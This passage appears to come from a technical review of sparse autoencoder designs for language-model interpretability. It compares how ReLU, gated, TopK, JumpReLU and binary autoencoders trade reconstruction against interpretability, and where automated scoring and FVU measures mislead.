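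Unlike the evidence above, Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* of June 2024 includes a ReLU baseline. Anthropic researchers trained standard (ReLU), gated and TopK autoencoders and scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which run each came from. The consistency scale ran from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). They found no discernible difference between the runs.

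But the raters had hidden the weakest activations from themselves. They looked only at the strongest examples and the top seven slices of the activation range, because the weak activations of gated and TopK latents looked different enough to reveal which design a latent came from. They also doubted that consistency at the weak end mattered much. The ratings therefore don't show which design has better weak activations. Because the slices have equal width, the hidden ones may contain most of a latent's firings.

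Two months later, Anthropic compared six kinds of autoencoder with automated tests. For one test, Claude wrote pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a certain concept, such as sarcasm or planned obsolescence. The researchers looked for latents that fired on only one sentence of a pair. They then gave Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, examples of the latent's activations and had it predict which sentence had activated the latent. In another test, they gave it the examples that most strongly activated each of two latents and had it predict which latent a further passage would activate.

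All the newer designs beat the ReLU autoencoder, but the tests couldn't reliably distinguish between the newer designs. This result is better evidence for the newer designs than the other ratings are, although it doesn't isolate weak activations. The team compared the designs at equal reconstruction error, where the newer ones need fewer active latents, so their advantage may come partly from having fewer weak activations to explain. The team had also kept only tests whose scores improved along with the training loss of ReLU autoencoders, so the tests may favour whatever lowers that loss. One version of the sentence test weighted each answer by activation strength, which made weak activations count for less.

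Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) aimed to compare autoencoder designs on equal terms in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations. They trained seven designs on the same data in the same order, targeting the same six L0 values from 20 to 640. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o mini describe 1,000 latents from each autoencoder, then predict which of 14 sequences would activate each one. Ten of the sequences were random, and two were those that activated the latent most strongly. The researchers sampled the other two with probability proportional to activation strength.

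This test includes very few weak activations. If a latent's activations are spread evenly from zero to its maximum, the lowest three deciles account for 9% of the total strength, so only about one test in six would include a sequence from those deciles among the two weighted ones. Some of the ten random sequences may also contain weak activations, especially for latents that fire often. For a rare latent, though, a judge that always answered "silent" would be right on nearly all the random sequences and score about 71%.

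ReLU autoencoders did worse than the others on five of the eight evaluations, but automated interpretability was not one of the five. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores often distinguish poorly between designs, though they found that a lower L0 often improves interpretability and that larger dictionaries generally score higher. TopK did outperform ReLU in the N2G comparison, which sampled activations at random instead of choosing strong ones.

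Two 2026 papers give more reasons for caution about small differences. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built baselines by forcing either the latents' directions or their activation patterns to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A test that barely separates the two is unlikely to detect a change at the weak end of each latent's range. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in automated scores.

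Small samples can also mislead. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared standard encoders with ones that use the cosine between the input and the latent's direction, ignoring the input's length. A pilot with 200 latents per design suggested that latents that fire rarely were easier to interpret in one cosine version. With 1,000 latents per design, the advantage disappeared, and all designs were within 2.1 percentage points of each other. That study divided latents by how often they fire, not by how strongly. Delisle and Tan compared five designs, including ReLU, but they tested whether latents recur between training runs.

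### Activations with no weak end at all

Quirke and colleagues tried a more drastic solution than a threshold. Their binary autoencoder uses TopK to select the active latents, then sets every positive activation to 1. Each latent is then either on or off, so it has no weak activations that could carry uninterpretable information. They trained through this step with a straight-through estimator, as JumpReLU does for its threshold.

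The researchers tested 400 latents from each model with detection and fuzzing. Both the descriptions and the tests used examples from across the activation range, along with randomly chosen passages where the latent didn't fire. On SmolLM2 135M, the binary transcoders matched or beat the ordinary TopK ones when every latent counted equally, but were often worse when latents were weighted by how often they fire. The binary version had a larger number of dense latents, some of which fired on over half of all tokens with no visible pattern. No latent in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10% of tokens.

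The researchers suspect that information from the weak deciles had moved into those dense latents, though they didn't trace it directly. That would support the view that thresholds move the problem elsewhere. The results differed on the larger SmolLM2 1.7B.

| F1 on SmolLM2 1.7B | Binary | Ordinary TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, latents weighted equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, latents weighted equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
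| Fuzzing, weighted by firing frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by firing frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary version did better on every measure. These figures come from a single training run of each kind, while the smaller model's results are averages over three runs. Quirke and colleagues still recommend against binary coders for most purposes, partly because they reconstruct activations less well.

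### How a cut can raise the average score

A latent's average score could rise clearly after thresholding without any activation becoming easier to explain. Suppose a description predicts a latent's activations with 50% accuracy in the lowest decile, and accuracy rises by four points per decile to 86% in the highest. The average is 68%. If thresholding sets the lowest three deciles to zero, the average of the remaining seven is 74%. The score has risen by six points, although the description fits every surviving activation exactly as well as before.

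Plotting accuracy by decile hides this, because deciles are relative to whatever activations remain. After the cut, the researcher divides the remaining activations into ten new groups. The new lowest decile comes entirely from the old fourth decile, so its accuracy is 62%. On a graph, accuracy at the weak end appears to have improved by 12 points, and the slope looks flatter. Two designs can therefore have different decile curves just because one leaves out the hardest cases.

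In Anthropic's June 2024 report, a gated autoencoder and a TopK autoencoder matched the automated score of a standard autoencoder that reconstructed much less well. The team saw this as a step forward, but noted that having many fewer weak activations may simply have made the scoring task easier, without much change in the middle and upper ranges.

Thresholding may help the person or model writing the description. Paulo and colleagues found that examples drawn evenly from all deciles can lead to a description that is too broad. Without the noisiest deciles, the description might become more specific and fit the remaining activations better. But leaving the weak examples out of the prompt could give the same benefit without changing the autoencoder.

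The average also leaves out the instances that the cut removes. Suppose the latent fired 1,000 times in a million tokens, and 120 of the 300 deleted firings were correct. Those 120 tokens now count as silent. A million tokens make about 31,000 passages of 32 tokens, so only around 0.4% of passages would contain a missed instance. A test with 50 random silent passages would include such a passage about one time in six. If the test also had 50 active passages, that passage would lower the score by only one answer in a hundred.

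Random silent passages are too easy in another way. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary latent with perfect scores on both fuzzing and detection. Its description was about the verb "search" and its variants, and it fired on "searching", "looking" and "quest". But on close reading, they found several instances of these words on which it stayed silent, some in the same passages as instances on which it fired. A random silent passage seldom contains the word, so the test had almost no chance of exposing this fault.

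### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better comparison would use ReLU and thresholded autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data to the same L0. Otherwise, a design could look better merely because fewer of its latents fire. The comparison should also apply several thresholds to one trained ReLU autoencoder, to isolate the effect of removing weak activations.

Deciles would have to give way to bins with the same limits for every design. One way to set them is by how much a firing contributes to the reconstruction. If $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error vector, then silencing latent $i$ raises the squared error by

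$$c_i = \|\mathbf{r} + f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2 - \|\mathbf{r}\|_2^2 = f_i^2\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2^2 + 2 f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}$$

Dividing $c_i$ by $\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ puts all tokens on the same scale. Firings that worsen the reconstruction have a negative $c_i$ and would go in a separate bin.

This measure is also fairer to ReLU autoencoders than raw activation size is. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 along a unit-length decoder direction, and shrinkage reduces the latent's activation to 0.7. The squared activation is then 0.49, less than half of what it would be without shrinkage. But silencing the latent raises the error from 0.09 to 1, so $c_i$ is 0.91, and the firing would usually fall in the same bin as an unshrunken one.

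The next step would be to test the description on new passages from every bin. Half of the passages where the latent is silent should have pre-activations just below the threshold. If the description fits 60% of the passages just above the threshold and 55% of those just below, the threshold is dividing instances of the same feature at an arbitrary point. If it fits 90% above and 5% below, the threshold is separating real instances from noise.

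Finally, the experiment has to count missed instances, as the work on feature sensitivity does. The table uses invented figures to show how the results could distinguish the possibilities.

| | Accuracy, weak bin | Accuracy, middle bin | Accuracy, strong bin | Instances caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 55% | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| The threshold only deletes | 55%, with far fewer firings | 70% | 85% | 80% |
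| The threshold leads to better latents | 70% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| The threshold moves the problem | 55%, with far fewer firings | 60% | 80% | 85% |

An ordinary average could rise in all three thresholded cases, as long as the weak bin was large enough to begin with.

Rare latents would make this experiment difficult in practice. Paulo and colleagues found that in one autoencoder with 131,000 latents, about 30% fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share was 15%. A latent that fired 200 times would have only 20 firings in each of ten bins, so the accuracy in one bin would be uncertain by around 20 percentage points. The experiment would need much more text, fewer bins, or results pooled over many latents.

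Some latents would also score badly for reasons unrelated to noise. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Testing such a latent's effect on the model's output would keep it from being counted as noise.

One recent method already tests both for instances that a latent misses and for difficult text on which it should stay silent. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model read a latent's description and write two sets of prompts, one that should activate the latent and one on closely related subjects that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a latent that fires on every prompt in the first set but also on half of the second gets 0.67. However, a prompt counts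 as active only if the activation exceeds a cutoff that the method computes for each description. Weak false positives below the cutoff therefore don't lower the score, and the deciding experiment would have to count them.

No published study appears to have run the whole experiment as of October 2026. The closest ones each include some of its parts.

| Study | Includes ReLU? | Same L0 across designs? | Scores by strength? | Silent text that is nearly right? | Counts missed instances? |
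|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | No | Only one design | Yes, by decile | No | No |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, human ratings | No | Approximately | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Yes | No, same reconstruction error | No, but one score is weighted by strength | Yes | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Yes | Approximately | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No comparison of designs | No | Yes | Yes |

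The *SAEBench* collection contains over 200 trained autoencoders in seven designs, including ReLU, so a team could skip much of the training and focus on the scoring.

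## What thresholds gain and cost in reconstruction

There is far more evidence about how thresholds affect reconstruction, their designers' main concern, than about whether they make weak activations easier to explain.

### Two questions about one curve

To compare designs, researchers usually draw a sparsity-fidelity curve for each. They keep the number of latents fixed, train several autoencoders at different levels of sparsity by varying $\lambda$ or $k$, and plot each one's error against its L0. The curve slopes downwards because more active latents allow a better reconstruction. A design whose curve lies entirely below another's reconstructs better at every level of sparsity. In their JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used delta loss as the main measure of error and FVU as a second, both computed on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens.

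People often confuse the gain from changing the design, which is the gap between two curves, with the loss in reconstruction from raising thresholds within one design, which is the slope of a single curve. Suppose a ReLU autoencoder has an FVU of 0.20 at an L0 of 100, while two JumpReLU autoencoders have FVUs of 0.15 at an L0 of 100 and 0.20 at an L0 of 50. Switching from the ReLU autoencoder to the JumpReLU one with an L0 of 50 halves L0 without raising FVU. But its FVU is still 0.05 higher than that of the JumpReLU autoencoder with lower thresholds.

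For JumpReLU, the slope follows from the threshold condition derived earlier, under which a marginal activation reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average. Near the settled thresholds, therefore,

$$\frac{d\,(\text{squared error})}{d\,L_0} = -\lambda$$

Removing one active latent per token raises squared error by $\lambda$. Reaching a lower L0 takes a larger $\lambda$, so the curve of squared error against L0 gets steeper as L0 falls.

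TopK autoencoders show the same steepening. For TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for FVU with $n$ latents, of which $k$ fire:

$$\text{FVU} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The table gives its values for a million latents. It also includes Delisle and Tan's measurements on GPT-2, which leave out the dominant direction, PC1.

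| | $k = 128$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, a million latents, from the formula | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2, 3,072 latents, measured outside PC1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

In both rows, each latent removed between 64 and 32 costs about twice as much as one removed between 128 and 64, or more.

A larger dictionary can make up for some of this. With 16 million latents and $k = 32$, the formula gives 0.30, slightly better than with a million latents and $k = 64$. A comparison of designs therefore has to hold the number of latents fixed or correct for it. The second term of the formula, 0.18 at $k = 128$ and 0.20 at $k = 32$, doesn't depend on $n$, so more latents can't reduce it. It may reflect structure or noise in the activations that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

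### How the designs compared in 2024

Gated autoencoders made the largest reported gain. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared them with ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their earlier paper. The gated autoencoders had a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity at every layer and site tested. At many of these, they needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. The researchers gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to make up for the extra computation in gated training. The gap was wider when both types were the same size.

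Some of the factor of two may come from weak activations that inflate a ReLU autoencoder's L0 but barely affect its fidelity. The researchers thought it plausible that pruning these activations after training would close part of the gap. Pruning probably can't close all of it, since halving L0 by pruning noticeably raised the loss in the Pythia-70M experiment.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same L0, and that this advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. With 32,768 latents, TopK's reconstruction error was about the same as that of gated autoencoders. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2, it had the lowest delta loss of the designs they tried, and it also did better in a comparison on GPT-4. At the same reconstruction error, TopK autoencoders still had a lower delta loss than the others, so their errors seem to lie in directions that affect the language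 model's predictions less.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the next design, JumpReLU, with TopK and gated autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B. They tested three sites in each of three layers, always with about 131,000 latents. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK and consistently beat the gated design. They called this a "mild improvement" and tested only one model thoroughly, although preliminary work on Pythia gave similar results.

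These studies used different models and training recipes, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. Switching from ReLU to some kind of threshold made a much larger difference to reconstruction than the choice of thresholded design.

### What researchers use now

The large public collections have adopted thresholds. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released over 2,000 JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3. The team chose JumpReLU because it reconstructs slightly better and lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and the 2026 collection for Qwen3 all use thresholds, but researchers still train TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders in 2026.

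Researchers now often use ReLU and gated autoencoders as baselines. ReLU autoencoders performed worse than other designs in SAEBench, although their latents are the most reproducible across training runs.

Experiments by Delisle and Tan are one reason to consider the ranking of the thresholded designs unsettled. The table shows results from GPT-2.

| Design | L0 | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64.0 | 0.139 |
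| JumpReLU, thresholds set from the data | 65.2 | 0.140 |
| JumpReLU, learned thresholds | 57.0 | 0.163 |
| Gated | 56.8 | 0.157 |
| Gated, with a small penalty on activation size | 55.1 | 0.147 |

The slope of the TopK curve suggests that reducing L0 from 64 to 57 would raise TopK's error by only about 0.006. JumpReLU with learned thresholds therefore reconstructed worse than TopK here, the reverse of what DeepMind found on Gemma 2 9B. The shorter training run may explain this, since learned thresholds can take a long time to settle. The run covered about 80 million activation vectors, drawn repeatedly from a set of 5 million, while DeepMind trained on 8 billion tokens. The figures also come from separate experiments, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

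In the last row, a penalty on activation size improved reconstruction. An L1 penalty strong enough to control sparsity causes shrinkage, but a small one added to a threshold evidently need not do harm. It may help by discouraging redundant latents that would otherwise split the dominant direction between them.

### Where the gain comes from

A thresholded autoencoder could reconstruct better because its activations have more accurate sizes, because it selects better latents on each token, or because its dictionary of decoder directions is better. Refinement, the test that Gao and colleagues used to check for shrinkage, isolates the sizes. For the set $S$ of latents that fired on a token, it finds the strengths that minimise

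$$\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with every } f_i \ge 0$$

Suppose that, apart from the decoder's constant vector, $\mathbf{x}$ is exactly $3\,\mathbf{d}_1$, and $\mathbf{d}_2$ has a dot product of 0.17 with $\mathbf{d}_1$. Because of shrinkage and leakage, the encoder gives the first latent 2.8 and the second 0.2, so the squared error is 0.066. Removing the weak activation with a threshold lowers the error to 0.04. Refinement removes the error entirely by raising the first latent to 3 and setting the second to zero. In this example, deleting the weak activation improves the reconstruction, but then correcting the strong one improves it more.

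Refinement raised activations on average only in the ReLU design, but it noticeably improved reconstruction in both designs and lowered the language model's loss. So even an encoder without shrinkage doesn't produce the best activation strengths.

Refining the activation strengths closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. TopK still reconstructed better when both designs used the best possible strengths, so its remaining advantage must come from its choice of latents, its dictionary of directions, or both. The test can't separate these two causes.

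This agrees with the study of gated autoencoders by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in which correcting the shrinkage of a trained ReLU autoencoder gave only a small part of the gated design's advantage. DeepMind's experiments with gradient pursuit suggest that the dictionary itself also matters, since some dictionaries remained better than others when the same search method was used to select the latents.

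Adding a threshold to a ReLU autoencoder after training can't be expected to give the full benefit of training with one. The threshold can remove leakage, and rescaling can undo much of the shrinkage, but the decoder directions are still the ones learned under the L1 penalty.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

All these comparisons depend on the measure of error. FVU adds up squared errors in every direction, so a direction with a very large variance can dominate it. As Delisle and Tan showed, massive activations put most of the variance of many language models along PC1. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

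$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$$

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dividing both sides by $(1 - w_1)$ and dropping that term gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B are the most extreme case. About 99.89% of that model's variance lies along PC1, and the other 0.11% is spread across all the other directions. The autoencoders leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but this is only 0.04% of the total, so they still explain 99.96% of the variance overall.

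| Model | Share of variance along PC1 | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen autoencoders look 180 times better than the Gemma ones by ordinary FVU, but they are worse outside PC1. Ordinary FVU is therefore unreliable for comparing models, or layers of one model, whenever $w_1$ differs.

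Comparisons between designs on the same activations are safer. If two designs both reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, the factor $1/(1 - w_1)$ is the same for both and their ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change if one of them makes even a small error along PC1. Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales the activation vectors to make their variance more even across directions. On Qwen, this reduced the error outside PC1 by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times what it was. Whitening therefore ranks worse by total FVU, even though it captured much more of the structure outside PC1.

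The language model also depends on PC1, so ignoring it would be a mistake. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value with a constant average, Qwen's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. In GPT-2, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, but using the average for each token position instead brought it back to 3.93. PC1 can therefore be essential to the model and still contain almost nothing specific to the text. Reporting the error outside PC1 together with delta loss would show how well an autoencoder reconstructs the rest of the activation and how much its errors affect the model's predictions.

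The confound probably doesn't overturn the comparisons from 2024. Gao and colleagues centred each activation vector and rescaled it to length one before training, which stops a few enormous vectors from dominating. Delisle and Tan tested one of OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders with and without this normalisation. On raw activations, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error, but on normalised activations it was 1.03 times. The typical ratio was also between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. It was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 for Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection for the Qwen models. Removing the roughly 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations lowered the ratio for the affected Qwen autoencoders to about 1.03.

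Delta loss avoids this problem, but dividing it by the increase in loss from deleting the activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, can also make an autoencoder look better than it is. Deleting the residual stream increases the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction seems to preserve nearly all of the model's performance. By that measure, OpenAI's largest autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model to the loss GPT-4 had with the reconstructed activations, which was about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

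### A better curve need not mean better latents

Gao and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if reconstruction were measured perfectly. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could have one for every possible direction, and so reconstruct every vector with a single active latent. No autoencoder could have a better curve, but this one would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

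This is easy to calculate in two dimensions. Suppose 100 latents are placed at equal angles around a circle, and only the nearest one fires. Every vector in the plane is within 1.8 degrees of a latent, so the squared error is at most $\sin^2(1.8°)$, or 0.1% of the vector's squared length. That holds whatever the vectors represent, even if no latent corresponds to a feature. With more dimensions, the number of latents required soon becomes impossibly large, but finer coverage could still account for part of the improvement from a larger dictionary. The experiments on artificial data showed another way to improve reconstruction. When too few latents can fire, latents that mix features reconstruct better than the true ones.

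Studies of language models also suggest that better reconstruction doesn't always come with more interpretable latents. Raters in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated study scored 342 latents as interpretable (2), possibly interpretable (1) or uninterpretable (0). The gated latents averaged 0.13 points more than the ReLU ones, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a significance test did not rule out that the two were equally interpretable. The raters concentrated on the strongest examples, so their scores provide little evidence about weak activations. Halving the number of active latents had at most a modest effect on how clear the strong examples were. SAEBench likewise found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve the other measures.

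The best sparsity for TopK depends on the measure. As Gao and colleagues increased $k$, reconstruction improved, and deleting a latent affected a smaller share of the model's possible next tokens. They took this narrower effect as a good sign. But N2G's token patterns described the latents less well. At $k = 512$, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activation vectors, many latents fired very often, and the effects of deleting them spread over more tokens again.

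They also tried to combine reconstruction and explanation in a single number. They replaced each latent's activation with the value its N2G explanation predicted, decoded the result, put it back into GPT-2 and measured the prediction loss. This measure ignores any signal the explanation misses, even if it helps reconstruction. The loss was lowest with more latents and a smaller $k$, whereas a smaller $k$ makes the loss worse when the actual activations are used. Weak activations that help reconstruction may therefore contribute little when only their explained part counts. However, N2G can describe only simple token patterns, and an explainer that understood more of the text might favour a larger $k$.
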